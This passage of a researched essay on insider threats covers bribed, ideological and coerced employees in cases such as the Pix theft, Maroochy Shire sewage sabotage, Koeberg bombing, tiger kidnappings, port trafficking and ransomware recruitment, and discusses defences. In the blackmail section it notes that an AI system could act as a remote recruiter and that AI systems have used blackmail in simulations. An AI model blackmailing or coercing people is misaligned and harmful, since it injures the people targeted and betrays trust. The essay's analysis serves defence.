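C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant-payment service Pix. In March 2025 a man approached João Nazareno Roque, a 48-year-old IT worker at C&M, at a bar in São Paulo. Roque later told police he had sold his login. He received R$5,000 for it, according to a report by the security firm Apura, available from LACNIC (2025). In May he received another R$10,000 for entering commands that gave the criminals remote access. The two payments totaled about $2,700, according to Greig's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*.

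Early on 30 June the thieves began sending money out of the central bank reserve account of BMP, a company that supplies banking services to other firms. Over about five hours they made 166 Pix transfers totalling R$541 million, nearly $100 million. BMP learned of the theft at about four in the morning, when an employee of another bank called about a transfer of R$18 million. Two more institutions reported losses of R$104 million and R$49 million to police, bringing the reported total to R$694 million. Press estimates of the total loss ranged from R$400 million to R$4 billion. BMP says it recovered R$160 million.

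Roque received R$15,000, about 1/36,000 of what BMP alone lost. He wasn't a senior employee. LACNIC describes him as a junior developer, and Correio Braziliense (2025) as a contracted IT operator who presented himself online as an electrician with more than 20 years of experience. His login was valuable because C&M's systems could send payments on behalf of its clients, but neither his pay nor his title reflected that, and he may not have understood what he was selling.

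C&M said that outsiders had obtained Roque's credentials through "social engineering", which usually means trickery, but the company also said that the man who approached him said he was linked to hackers and promised him money. If that is true, Roque knew he was taking a bribe, though he may not have known how much the thieves planned to steal. Police arrested him on 3 July and arrested two people for laundering the money two weeks later. The investigation was still open when Apura wrote its report that August, so the figures for what he received come from his confession to police, not from a court's findings.

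The theft also disrupted Pix at nearly 300 institutions, because the central bank disconnected C&M on 30 June to prevent further losses and did not let it partly resume until 3 July. The thieves did not appear to want an outage, but an attacker who did might have bought the same login.

### From selling access to causing damage

The phone-company employees mostly did small, repeatable tasks that resembled their ordinary work. They earned money each time and didn't have to watch anyone get hurt. AT&T's losses were spread across its shareholders and customers. Roque's case fits this pattern less well, since he received only two payments and the harm was enormous, but he too did his part at a keyboard, weeks before the transfers.

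Stopping a water pump or opening a breaker has few of these features. An operator may be able to do it only once before investigators arrive, so he cannot build up trust in the recruiter by starting with a small job. He would also foresee the harm to his own town. None of the recruiters in these cases asked anyone to damage equipment or cut off a service, so the cases cannot show how many of the employees who sold access would have refused to do so.

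But a saboteur might not have to ask for that. He could ask an office worker at a power company for a login or for help with remote access, much as the thieves asked Roque, and the employee could assume that the buyer wanted to steal data. Telecom and payment cases are fairly good evidence of how employees would respond to such a request, because it would look the same to them whatever the buyer intended. They are much weaker evidence that the buyer could then reach the control system.

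The typical price of an employee's help could also be far higher than R$15,000 or $1,000 a swap, because these cases include only employees who accepted a bribe, not those who would have held out for ten times as much or refused any amount. A higher typical price would do little to protect a large company, since a recruiter who needs only one login can keep asking until he finds someone who will sell it cheaply.

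## Insiders who sabotaged infrastructure, and who set them on

The telecom and payment employees sold access, but none of them set out to damage equipment. Vitek Boden did set out to do damage, but nobody recruited him. In early 2000 he spent about three months disrupting the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia. He had resigned from the contractor that installed the system, and the district council had refused him a job. His case is good evidence of what one knowledgeable insider can do to pumps and alarms.

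Cases in which an outsider asked an insider to commit sabotage are harder to find. The clearest example is the 1982 bombing of the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa. A banned political movement had asked a draughtsman who had worked there to attack it. In 2022, a contractor's employee shut down a generating unit at Camden, another South African power station, but it is unclear whether anyone prompted him to do it.

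### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire had about 120,000 people, and its sewers carried an average of 35 million litres of sewage a day through 142 pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that each station had a small computer that could start and stop the pumps, send alarms and exchange messages with a central computer by analogue two-way radio.

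Boden had been site supervisor on this project for about two years for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He left the firm in December 1999 after a disagreement, then asked the council for work. The council told him to try again later, and turned him down when he did so in January. The faults began later that month, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), although the jury convicted him only of acts from about 28 February onwards.

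Each station identified itself on the radio network by a number, and the system could not reliably check that a message came from the station whose number it carried. Boden had the same model of computer that the stations used, a suitable radio, and a laptop with the software that Hunter Watertech's engineers used to configure the stations. He gave his equipment a real station's number, which let him send false data and commands that the rest of the system accepted. Pumps stopped when they should have been running. Alarms failed to reach the central computer, which also lost contact with some of the stations.

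At first the staff blamed the installation, because the system was new and already produced three or four faults on a bad day. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. Robert Stringfellow, the council's engineer in charge, later observed that station settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself. Nobody could look up who had changed them, because the system kept no log.

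In February Hunter Watertech began recording the radio traffic, and an employee, Mr Yager, examined the recordings. The bad messages seemed to come from station 14, but when he went there he found the equipment working normally, with no sign of tampering. He changed the station's number from 14 to 3, so that any later message from "station 14" had to come from somewhere else. On 16 March, during another malfunction, more messages arrived from "station 14". Yager blocked them for a while, but then the intruder briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and went on sending messages as station 1. A faulty machine might have kept repeating the same wrong message, but it would hardly have switched to another station's number after Yager blocked the first one.

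He continued even after it was known that a person was responsible. The central computer could no longer control the pumps properly, so the council sent workers out to run them by hand, but this was not enough. On 26 March about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed, ran along more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and reached a tidal canal. An environmental official said that marine life died and the creek turned black.

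That volume is only about half an hour of the district's average flow. The damage was nasty but local, and the wider sewerage service kept running. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the number of faults did not return to normal until October, about six months after the last intrusion.

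On the evening of 23 April, someone using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. At about 10 p.m., police stopped Boden's car near one of the system's radio repeaters. They found a laptop, a radio set to the system's frequencies and a station computer set to number 4. The station computer's serial number showed that it should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession. The laptop's startup and shutdown times fitted the attacks in Yager's log.

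Abrams and Weiss write in their opening summary that Boden was caught by coincidence in a traffic stop, but in their detailed account police already suspected him and had him under surveillance. The difference matters for estimating how long a saboteur can operate before being caught. Boden operated for about three months and was caught mostly through patient work on the radio log.

Secondary accounts also get the court outcome wrong. According to the case history in Queensland Judgments, the jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts: 27 of using a restricted computer without consent, one of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions, counts 21 to 26, leaving 24, but did not change his sentence. In June 2003 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Abrams and Weiss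 list the appeal as "rejected", with a date in March 2002.

Boden argued in his defence that equipment faults or mistakes by council staff could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages sent on the same day from three different numbers. Two engineers answered that maintenance staff had probably sent the others while trying to undo the damage. The defence failed on most counts, but Boden could raise it because sabotage through a control system looks so much like malfunction.

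Witnesses said the intruder knew the system in more detail than even the council's own technical staff were likely to. Yet Boden had never worked for the council. A utility can watch its own employees and cancel their passes, but it may not know when a contractor's engineer resigns in anger, or what equipment he takes with him. Boden would have been a good candidate for a recruiter looking for someone to damage the pumps, but he didn't need one because he already had the knowledge, the equipment and a grudge.

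### Koeberg, 1982

Rodney Wilkinson had access to South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant and a motive to sabotage it, but lacked the means. He opposed nuclear power and apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule. In the late 1970s he took a job at the plant, then under construction near Cape Town, because he needed the money, and worked there for 18 months as a draughtsman for one of the contractors. In December 1982, while working there for a different contractor, he planted four limpet mines (explosive charges that attach to metal with magnets) for the African National Congress (ANC), which the government had banned.

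Most of what is known about how this came about comes from interviews Wilkinson gave Carrim more than 35 years later, in *Rodney Wilkinson*. He warns that he may sometimes remember the story as people have told it rather than as it happened.

By Wilkinson's account, nobody approached him. During his first job he asked a colleague to photocopy a thick book of plans that described the plant room by room, and said that the company would not like it. The colleague did it anyway, as a friend, apparently without knowing what the copy was for. Without this small favour, the ANC might never have taken an interest.

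Accounts differ on whose idea the theft was. Van Wyk (2015), in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*, writes that Wilkinson's girlfriend, Heather Gray, convinced him to steal the plans. Wilkinson says she learned of the plans only after he had stolen them. He says she did suggest going to the ANC, because he and his friends had talked about sabotaging Koeberg and were getting nowhere.

In early 1981 the couple moved to newly independent Zimbabwe, where friends of friends put them in touch with the ANC. Wilkinson handed over the plans by March and heard nothing for about four months. When he complained that the plant would soon start up, Mac Maharaj, a senior ANC figure, came to see him. Wilkinson had assumed that a trained team, perhaps a Soviet one, would carry out any attack, but Maharaj asked whether he would do it himself.

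He was shaken and took about a month to agree, and then he promised only to try. By then he was partway through a course of political reading, which he discussed at weekends with his contact in Zimbabwe. He gives this training as one of his reasons for agreeing, along with years of wanting to do something and his brutal treatment in the army. The ANC then stopped communicating again, and in February 1982 he had to press it for a response a second time.

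Wilkinson made the first move at Koeberg by offering information that nobody had asked for, but the ANC then asked him for something much more dangerous. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999), which gave him amnesty, described him and Gray as members of the ANC's armed wing, which had "ordered" them to damage the plant. That is a fair description of the last few months, but the commission was deciding whether the act had a political purpose, and its short decision leaves out how they came to be given that order.

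The ANC had good reason to be slow, because the white South African who had turned up with the plans of a nuclear plant might have been working for the police. Van Wyk reports that the movement vetted him and had Soviet and Western nuclear scientists authenticate the plans. Wilkinson thinks the ANC asked him to do the job mainly because it was suspicious of him, and also because he might be able to get back onto the site. Aboobaker Ismail, who commanded the operation, later told Wilkinson that he had gone to their first meeting thinking it was a trap. The group that tried to bribe the Tesla employee did send its man into a trap.

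Between April and December 1982 Wilkinson met his commander about seven times, always outside South Africa. They narrowed down the targets, worked out a cover story for his return and discussed how he and Gray were coping. He went back to the employment agency that had placed him before and started work at Koeberg on 19 July. Nobody ran a background check on him, though one would have turned up his desertion from the army and his views on nuclear power.

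The ANC gave him R1,000 for travel, but every reason he gives for the attack is political. He still needed a great deal of support. He says he had doubts every day and began to imagine people were following him, and that Gray kept him sane. He was not sure until the last moment that he would go through with it. Guards once caught him with vodka near the control room, in an area his badge did not cover. One of the senior guards knew him from the squash club, and he was back at work afterwards.

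Wilkinson had already left the country when the mines went off, one after another, over about 24 hours on 18 and 19 December. They exploded on the heads of both reactors and among cables under the control rooms. The ANC had planned the attack to avoid deaths and radioactive fallout, according to the Mail & Guardian (1995), and had timed it for a weekend when the site would be nearly empty. The uranium fuel on the site was out of reach of the explosions.

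Estimates made at the time put the damage at R450 million to R500 million and the delay at up to ten months. By 1999, reports gave the delay as 18 months. *The man who blew up Koeberg* (Davis, 2020) puts the damage at $519 million. These estimates for a half-built plant are best read as showing that the attack cost hundreds of millions, vastly more than the damage Boden did.

A plant executive, Paul Semark, later claimed that the authorities had expected an attack and had identified 16 December as the likely date. The Mail & Guardian calls this an extraordinary claim and points out that it doesn't explain why they failed to prevent the attack. If Semark was right, the date alone would have been little help in finding the attacker among the roughly 5,000 people working on the site.

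Investigators never publicly identified the bomber. A former head of Eskom, the state electricity company that owned the plant, suggested a possible link to Germany's Baader-Meinhof group, but nobody has confirmed it. The ANC's statements were not reliable either. It had also claimed responsibility for an electrical fire at Koeberg in July 1982, which the plant's management disputed. Wilkinson's name came out only in 1995, a year after the ANC won power, and he received amnesty in 1999 under a law that required full disclosure. If the ANC had lost, he would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the best-documented case of recruited sabotage might still be unsolved.

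### Camden, 2022

Eskom's coal-fired power stations have suffered a long run of sabotage. In November 2022, while discussing one of the few cases in which Eskom had a confession, its head of security, Karen Pillay, said the company had always suspected some of its maintenance contractors and employees of the sabotage.

On 10 November a man who worked for a maintenance contractor at Camden, in Mpumalanga province, let the oil drain out of a bearing. According to Eskom's *Internal saboteur arrested at Camden Power Station* (2022), the mills that supplied Unit 4 with fuel then failed, and the unit shut down. Accounts differ over which machine the bearing belonged to. Nova News' *Camden Power Station saboteur senteced to 20 years behind bars* (2026) places it in a turbine, while prosecutors quoted in The Citizen mentioned the unit's main bearing and an overheated shaft. The accounts agree that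 the sabotage required authorised access to the machine, but no computer or special knowledge of the control system.

Police arrested Simeon Shongwe five days later. The damage came to R22,726,180, according to SAnews' *Eskom contract worker sentenced to 35 years in prison* (2026). Shongwe was out on bail for much of the next three years. In January 2026 a court in Ermelo sentenced him to 20 years for tampering with essential infrastructure and 15 years for theft. The terms run concurrently, so he faces 20 years, although Eskom (2026) welcomed a "35-year sentence".

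Eskom said he wanted the breakdown to bring his employer more repair work. In its statement about the confession, Eskom did not mention a payment, anyone who asked him to do it, or any knowledge on his employer's part, and neither did Nova News or The Citizen in reporting the sentence. A worker on a wage gains little when his company wins another contract, unless he expects overtime, fears losing his job or has been promised a share. He would have acted alone for either of the first two reasons, but a promised share would involve a recruiter.

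Even then, the recruiter might not be an outsider. If a supervisor had told him to do it, the supervisor would also have had authorised access to the power station, and this would be a case of insiders colluding for profit. Contractors who are paid to repair what breaks already have a motive for sabotage, whereas a foreign intelligence service or a ransomware group would have to pay an insider to commit it. Eskom's troubles are therefore a poor guide to how often outsiders can buy sabotage. The company's loss figures don't measure this either, because the R221 million it reported in April 2025 covers infrastructure vandalism in general.

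### Comparing the cases by who made the first move

| | Maroochy, 2000 | Koeberg, 1982 | Camden, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Boden, alone | Wilkinson offered the plans; the ANC then asked him to attack | Shongwe, as far as the published evidence goes |
| Motive | Anger at a former employer and at the council | Opposition to apartheid and nuclear power | More repair work for his employer |
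| Access | Knowledge, software and equipment from his old job | A contractor's pass to the site | A contractor's access to the machinery |
| Damage | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled; more than A$676,000 in costs | R450–500 million; start-up delayed by 10 to 18 months | R22.7 million; one generating unit shut down |
| How it ended | Arrest after about three months; two years in prison | Escape; publicly named in 1995; amnesty in 1999 | Arrest after five days; 20 years in prison |

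None of these cases involved an operator who wrecked equipment after a stranger offered him money. Koeberg comes closest, but the insider there had wanted to sabotage the plant for years before anyone asked him to. These cases therefore provide no evidence that money can turn an otherwise contented employee into a saboteur.

The three cases can't show that it never happens, either, because they are a tiny sample and the wider record is also thin. Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector*, searched public reports from any country up to May 2019 and selected only 15 incidents, including Maroochy, for which they found detailed, verified information. Insider threats recurred in that set. A bribed employee who caused what looked like an ordinary breakdown would be among the most likely to be missed. Staff at Maroochy blamed the installation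 for weeks, and at Camden a missing plug could easily have passed for bad maintenance.

The Koeberg case shows more clearly what a recruiter can add. Wilkinson and his friends had talked about sabotage but had not carried any out. The ANC gave him explosives, help with choosing targets, a cover story and somebody to report to, and he then carried out the sabotage. Boden and Shongwe needed none of this. An outside party therefore seems to matter most to people who are already willing but lack the equipment, the plan or the nerve.

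The sabotage also took a long time, about 21 months from the handover of the plans to the explosions, and Wilkinson spent much of the first year waiting for the ANC. He had to move to another country, find the right people through acquaintances and remind them twice that he was waiting. Others with the same views and similar access may have given up or never found anyone to ask, and the rate at which employees accept offers would not count them. The number of recruited saboteurs could then depend as much on how easily willing insiders can find a sponsor as on how many employees would accept an offer.

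All three men came in through contractors, and none of them was an operator. That may be chance, but it fits the Australian government's warning about contractors. A contractor's employee may feel less loyalty to a plant he will leave when the job ends, and he may not live nearby or expect to suffer from the damage. Operators could well be harder to recruit for sabotage than these cases suggest, but these cases include no operator for comparison.

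An insider who acts from conviction also has limits that a bribed one might not have. Wilkinson says that he and the ANC discussed at length how to avoid killing anyone. He accepted that someone might die, and says a death would not have made him think the attack was wrong. But a recruiter who wanted an attack on Koeberg to release radiation over Cape Town would have had to find somebody else, or lie to him about what the mines were for.

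## Employees forced to help by threats, blackmail and kidnapping

Wilkinson had wanted to sabotage Koeberg for years, but he still took a month to agree to do it himself. An attacker who holds an employee's family at gunpoint doesn't need the employee to be willing. Vetting offers little protection against this. It looks for debts, criminal contacts and divided loyalties, which make a person easier to bribe or persuade, but an employee with none of these can still be coerced through threats to their family.

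Coercion is also harder than bribery to keep secret once the threat ends. A coerced employee is a victim with good reason to call the police, whereas a bribed employee has committed a crime for money and wants it kept quiet as much as the recruiter does. An attacker can therefore force a single act with a threat that lasts one evening, but needs a lasting threat to keep secret access for months.

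### The Northern Bank robbery, 2004

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold an employee's family hostage to force the employee to commit a crime at work. The name refers to the way the criminals watch their victims beforehand, like a tiger stalking prey. The practice grew out of a tactic of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which forced people to plant car bombs by kidnapping others.

On the night of Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of Chris Ward and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, who worked for Northern Bank, then the largest retail bank in Northern Ireland. Men disguised as police officers tied McMullan up and took his wife away. The gang brought Ward to McMullan, while other gunmen stayed with Ward's family. At six in the morning the gang ordered the two men to go to work as usual at the bank's headquarters in Belfast, then left.

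The gang had given Ward and McMullan mobile phones and kept in touch with them throughout the day. On its orders, Ward carried a bag containing about £1 million out of the bank and handed it to one of the robbers at a bus stop. Investigators later saw this as a test run. After the bank closed, the two men loaded crates of banknotes onto trolleys and told the guards they were taking out rubbish. A van collected the money in two trips. The gunmen left Ward's family at about nine that evening. The gang released McMullan's wife near a forest, and she had hypothermia when she reached a house. At eleven Ward called the police, as the gang had instructed.

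The robbers stole £26.5 million and paid the two insiders nothing. They needed only a two-hour start, so they didn't try to keep the crime secret. But they needed many people, including gunmen at two houses and a crew for the van, as well as a place to hold McMullan's wife.

The police and the British and Irish governments blamed the IRA, which denied it. Nobody has been convicted of the robbery itself. In the best-known related case, Ted Cunningham, a financial adviser in County Cork, was convicted of laundering some of the money. A court quashed his conviction in 2012 because the search warrant was invalid. At his retrial in 2014, he pleaded guilty to two counts and received a suspended sentence.

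Almost a year after the robbery, police also arrested Ward, and prosecutors charged him as the gang's inside man. The prosecution case relied on his behaviour before and during the raid, a suspicious change to the work rota, and discrepancies in his statements. Ward complained that the police had detained him for longer than the gang had held his family. At his trial in 2008, the prosecution offered no evidence and accepted that the rota change was a chance decision by management, and the judge acquitted him.

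A coerced employee and a colluding one would have done much the same things that day, and an honest man could easily give inconsistent statements after a night with gunmen. Ward's treatment gives other employees a reason to hesitate before going to the police. It also shows that the labels in a collection of cases can be unreliable, because investigators may record a victim as an accomplice, and a willing participant can claim he was threatened.

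In February 2009, a gang in Dublin used the same method on Shane Travers, a 24-year-old junior employee of the Bank of Ireland. The gang held his girlfriend and two other people hostage and forced him to take €7.6 million from the bank's cash centre. The robbery was the largest from a bank in the Republic of Ireland's history. Travers was useful to the gang despite his junior rank because he had access to the cash.

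### Money and threats in European ports

Cocaine traffickers need somebody inside a port to locate a container, move it or let their people through a gate. Lieselot Bisschop, a professor who studies drug crime in Rotterdam, says in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Will new staff screening keep drug criminals out of our port?* that the port's physical and digital security is now so good that smuggling is almost impossible without help from staff. That is better support than the British and American agencies gave for their argument that strong defences make insiders more valuable. But RAND's *Cocaine trafficking via seaports*, which draws on published research and interviews, finds that as Rotterdam tightened security, traffickers also turned to smaller shipments, digital infiltration and logistics sites away from the main terminals.

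In October 2025 an anonymous investigating judge in Antwerp published an open letter warning that Belgium was turning into a narco-state. The judge wrote that criminal organisations buy the cooperation of port workers or obtain it with threats, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium is turning into a narco state*. Moving a container takes ten minutes and earns €100,000, while moving a sports bag earns €20,000 and sometimes €50,000, according to the extracts in Freight News' *Belgian judge warns smugglers running ‘narco-state’*.

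Payments are lower at other ports and for other jobs. The German broadcaster DW puts the usual payment in Hamburg at four to five figures per job. In the BBC's *The ‘cocaine collectors’ retrieving smuggled drugs in Rotterdam*, a masked man who retrieves drugs from containers says a worker can earn €500 by lending out a pass until the next day. The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, so there is no standard payment for a port worker. The judge has inside knowledge of large investigations, but was writing to raise an alarm and may have chosen striking examples. The masked man may have been boasting.

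He also says that a customs officer who refuses to help will agree very quickly once his children are threatened. Andre Kramer, an employer at the port, tells the BBC that criminals have approached his staff at home and asked them, for instance, to place containers near a fence, but that some of the staff have resigned because they were scared. A worker who resigns has not helped the traffickers but may not have reported them either, and the port has lost an honest employee.

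Traffickers would have little reason to pay anyone €100,000 if threats worked as well as the collector claims. They may pay because a frightened worker might go to the police or leave, while a paid one is likely to come back for the next shipment. Payment also gives whoever pays a hold over the worker, as the Tesla employee pointed out to Kriuchkov. DW warns that people who have started working for the traffickers may find it hard to get out, so a docker who first helped for a bribe can later be coerced.

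The port payments are therefore hard to compare with other bribes. A container mover's €100,000 is far more than the roughly $2,700 Roque received in Brazil, but part of it may be compensation for danger. Some workers would also have refused the money if they had felt safe doing so, and the figures cannot show how many.

Some people in the trade apparently help traffickers without being pressured. Belgian prosecutors have asked for an eight-year sentence for Steven V., a 34-year-old Antwerp freight forwarder (someone who arranges the shipping of other companies' goods). He allegedly offered traffickers a "subscription" at €100,000 a month, with two containers always ready, according to Roel (2026), in *Antwerpse expediteur bood drugsmilieu "abonnement" van ton per maand aan*. If the allegation is true, he was selling a service, and it would be hard to believe that traffickers had forced him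 into it.

It is also unclear how many workers traffickers approach. According to NL Times' *Drug criminals increasingly targeting truckers in the Netherlands*, the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws spoke to more than 50 truckers who had received offers or threats from criminals in the previous three years. This shows that such approaches are not flukes, but it doesn't show what share of truckers are approached, because the count includes only those who had been. It also combines offers with threats.

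The workers most at risk also differ from port to port. RAND finds that in Le Havre, where labour organisations have a strong hold on dock work, the risk of coercion centres on dockers and their access. In Rotterdam the vulnerable jobs are spread across technical, logistics and IT roles. An employer there who protected only the people who physically handle containers would miss many of the workers at risk.

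Belgium has responded partly by screening port staff. By January 2026 the authorities had checked 16,678 people and given roughly 320 of them (about 1.92%) a negative security assessment, which bars them from critical jobs but not from the port itself (The Brussels Times, *Hundreds of Port of Antwerp workers suspended for failing drug tests*). Despite its title, the article describes security checks by the federal police. By October the number of negative assessments in the Flemish ports had reached 590, including 55 Antwerp dockers (Crimesite, *Alle Belgische havenmedewerkers krijgen screening*, 2026).

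These figures don't measure how many workers are corrupt. One employee of the shipping company MSC, for example, lost his position after taking two ecstasy pills at a festival, and got it back on appeal. Most of those checked by January were office staff, and the assessment of more than ten thousand dockers was only beginning. Screening may well remove people with ties to traffickers, but it can't identify which honest workers traffickers will threaten later. If it works, it may give traffickers more reason to threaten honest workers, since fewer willing ones will be left.

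Prosecutions don't show how much of the help is forced either. In late October 2026, police arrested several dockers and two managers in a cocaine investigation centred on quay 1742 in Antwerp, and seized vehicles, watches and cash (Roel, 2026, *Havenmedewerkers en twee leidinggevenden opgepakt in onderzoek naar cocaïnesmokkel via Antwerpen*). Expensive watches would suggest that someone was paid, but wouldn't rule out that they were threatened first. If the accusation against the managers is true, a docker who reported a threat to his boss could have been reporting it to someone working with the traffickers.

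### Blackmail and the Delilah malware

Blackmailers threaten to reveal a secret rather than to use violence. When the secret is an intimate image or message, investigators call the crime sextortion. Most blackmailers who use such images presumably want money or more images, but one might instead demand an infrastructure employee's login.

In July 2016 several technology publications reported on Delilah, malware that supposedly helped criminals pressure people into acting as insiders. *Have you met Delilah?* (Litan, 2016), by an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described it based on a report by the Israeli security firm Diskin Advanced Technologies. Delilah reached people's computers through downloads from adult and gaming sites. It then gathered information about their families and workplaces and could film them through their webcams.

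By Litan's own account, Delilah did not work very well. It produced error messages when it tried to use the webcam, and it could freeze the victim's screen for more than ten seconds. It also still took a lot of human work to go through the victims, find the ones who worked for a desirable target and decide who could be extorted. Only closed groups of hackers had it.

Litan named no victim, employer or theft. Three days later The Register's *Extortion trojan watches until crims find you doing something dodgy* (2016) described Delilah as probably the first code written to extort people into stealing insider data, citing the same firm and analyst. Neowin's *Delilah malware utilizes webcams to blackmail victims into spillling company secrets* went further and presented it as something criminals were already using on employees. All three reports rest on one company's discovery. They are decent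 evidence that somebody built a tool for this purpose in 2016, but no evidence that any employee gave in to it.

The threats against port workers are much better documented, with an employer, a judge and dozens of truckers describing them. But most are threats of violence, and a worker who would give in to protect his children might not do so to protect his reputation. An employee blackmailed over a secret can also end the threat by telling his employer or partner himself, however painful that is, an option a hostage's family doesn't have.

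Blackmail could last much longer than a kidnapping, because the blackmailer can keep a copy of a compromising image indefinitely. An employee who hands over a login gets no proof that the image has been deleted, and helping the attacker gives him a worse secret to hide. This would suit an attacker who wants months of access. It also gives employees a reason to refuse the first demand, since complying does not end the threat.

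### Which threats work from a distance

A tiger kidnapping can't be done remotely because somebody has to guard the hostages, and each guard may leave evidence or talk. A recruiter abroad could hire a local gang, but would then depend on criminals who might prefer to rob the bank for themselves.

Threats of violence are harder to classify. Anyone can send one by message, but the employee has to believe that somebody nearby would carry it out. Traffickers in Antwerp or Rotterdam have a local reputation for violence that makes even a vague warning frightening. A stranger without that reputation would have to hope that the employee doesn't test the threat, or show that he could reach the employee's home, which again requires people nearby.

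Blackmail with images or messages can take place entirely online, because the blackmailer can obtain the secret and publish it from anywhere. This makes it the form of coercion most available to a recruiter with no local help, including an AI system, and AI systems have already used blackmail in simulations. Sorting victims made Delilah laborious to use in 2016, but software can now do this kind of reading and matching with little human effort. A blackmailer would still need a damaging secret about someone with useful access, and most employees may not have a secret they would commit a crime to hide.

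### Duress codes, time locks and amnesties

Employers can limit what an employee is able to do under threat. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, or for a fixed delay after somebody enters the code, even if the employee tries to open it sooner. It works best when criminals know about it in advance and decide not to take hostages. A gang that discovers the lock after taking a family hostage may become more dangerous, so banks have good reason to advertise their time locks.

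Time locks would suit control rooms less well. An operator may have to open a breaker or stop a pump within seconds to prevent an accident, so a compulsory delay could itself cause damage. A delay makes more sense for actions that are rarely urgent, such as changing the alarm settings at a pumping station.

A duress code opens the door or logs the employee in as the normal code would, but silently alerts a security centre, so the employee appears to comply. The police response can then start hours earlier than if the employee called after the hostages were freed. But the employee has to remember the code under extreme stress and trust the police not to arrive with sirens on while gunmen are in the house. After the Dublin robbery, Ireland's justice minister, Dermot Ahern, criticised the Bank of Ireland for failing to follow "established protocols". Such protocols are very hard to follow for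 a 24-year-old whose girlfriend is a hostage, and a plan that relies on his courage is weaker than one that lets someone outside the building stop the money from leaving.

Requiring two people for a sensitive act would force attackers to control both of them, which is harder but still possible, as the Belfast gang showed by controlling two employees.

To counter slower forms of pressure, employers mostly need people to come forward early. In June 2026 the Belgian authorities launched PortAware, a campaign of videos and online training that teaches port and shipping staff to recognise suspicious situations. Workers can report these through the existing PortWatch system, anonymously if they wish, according to BRF's *Kampagne soll Hafenmitarbeiter vor kriminellen Einflüssen schützen*. Anonymity helps a docker who fears the traffickers or distrusts his manager, but it doesn't fully protect one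 who has already lent somebody a pass for €500, because a proper investigation of his report may lead back to him.

An amnesty would give that docker a way out. The employer would promise not to dismiss people who report a first lapse before it causes serious harm, and prosecutors would have to agree not to charge them. Under a generous amnesty, some workers might take the money and confess afterwards. Limiting it to people who report promptly and hand over the payment would remove most of that temptation.

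Strict vetting can discourage workers from reporting blackmail. If a worker believes he could lose his job for taking two ecstasy pills at a festival, a trafficker who finds out can threaten to tell the authorities. An employer that wants workers to report blackmail has to make admitting the secret less risky for them than committing the crime the blackmailer demands.

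## Ransomware groups' advertisements and direct offers to employees

Ransomware groups trying to recruit employees mostly offer money rather than make threats, and they can do this remotely. They have put invitations on victims' screens, posted them on Telegram and messaged individual employees. Some of these offers are well documented because they reached security researchers or journalists, but there is much less evidence about employees who accepted.

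### LockBit, DemonWare and Lapsus$

In the summer of 2021, the ransomware group LockBit advertised for insiders by replacing the desktop wallpaper on victims' computers with ransom instructions and a recruitment message. The message opened with "Would you like to earn millions of dollars?" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021). LockBit wanted logins to any company's network, or someone to run its malware at work. It guaranteed anonymity, according to Trend Micro's *LockBit Resurfaces With Version 2.0*.

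Employees of a company whose systems LockBit had already locked had little left to sell there, so its advertisements were probably most useful for reaching people with access to other companies, such as outside consultants who came to repair the damage. WaterISAC's *LockBit Ransomware Recruiting Insiders to Breach Corporate Networks* (2021), a notice to water utilities, explains that LockBit's partners often bought access from other criminals, and that recruiting insiders would let them avoid doing so. The notice gives no example of a water company's employee receiving an offer.

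On 12 August 2021 the email security firm Abnormal Security blocked messages asking its customers' employees to run ransomware called DemonWare. The sender offered $1 million in Bitcoin, or 40% of an expected $2.5 million ransom. *Nigerian Ransomware* (Hassold, 2021) describes how the firm posed as a fictitious employee and chatted with the sender on Telegram for five days. The sender soon said he hoped to charge the employee's company $250,000. When the "employee" said the company's annual revenue was $50 million, he lowered the figure to $120,000, which would have made a 40% share worth $48,000.

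The sender was a man in Nigeria using free software. He had collected executives' details from LinkedIn and tried to steal their passwords, and he turned to bribery only when that failed. In November KrebsOnSecurity reported that the Nigerian authorities had arrested a suspect. Yet ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) attributes the emails to a "DemonWare ransomware collective". A list of ransomware groups that recruit insiders can therefore include one person working alone with someone else's malware. The case also shows how little effort an approach by email takes, since he could send one to every executive whose address he found.

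The hacking group Lapsus$ was much more capable. On 10 March 2022, soon after breaching Nvidia and Samsung, it asked on its Telegram channel for employees of telecom, software and gaming, call-centre and server-hosting companies. Rapid7's *Cybercriminals' Recruiting Effort Highlights Need for Proper User Access Controls* (2022) says the group wanted people who could give it remote access to their employers' networks, and had relied on phishing until then.

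### Medusa's offer to a BBC reporter

In July 2025, days after Brazilian police arrested Roque for selling his login, a stranger called Syndicate messaged Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on Signal. Tidy's *You'll never need to work again* recounts that Syndicate claimed to recruit for the ransomware group Medusa and offered Tidy 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer.

Tidy consulted a senior editor and replied that he was potentially interested but needed to know how the deal worked. Syndicate said he wanted Tidy's login details and security code. He then raised the offer to 25% of the final ransom and said the group would aim to extract 1% of the BBC's revenue. He thought the group could demand tens of millions.

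Later accounts changed some details of the offers. NCC Group (2026), a security company, says that Medusa increased its offer when the first approach failed, although Tidy had not refused. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds* describes the second offer as a quarter of 1% of the BBC's revenues. The offer was a quarter of whatever ransom the BBC paid, so Tidy would have received that sum only if the BBC paid the full 1%.

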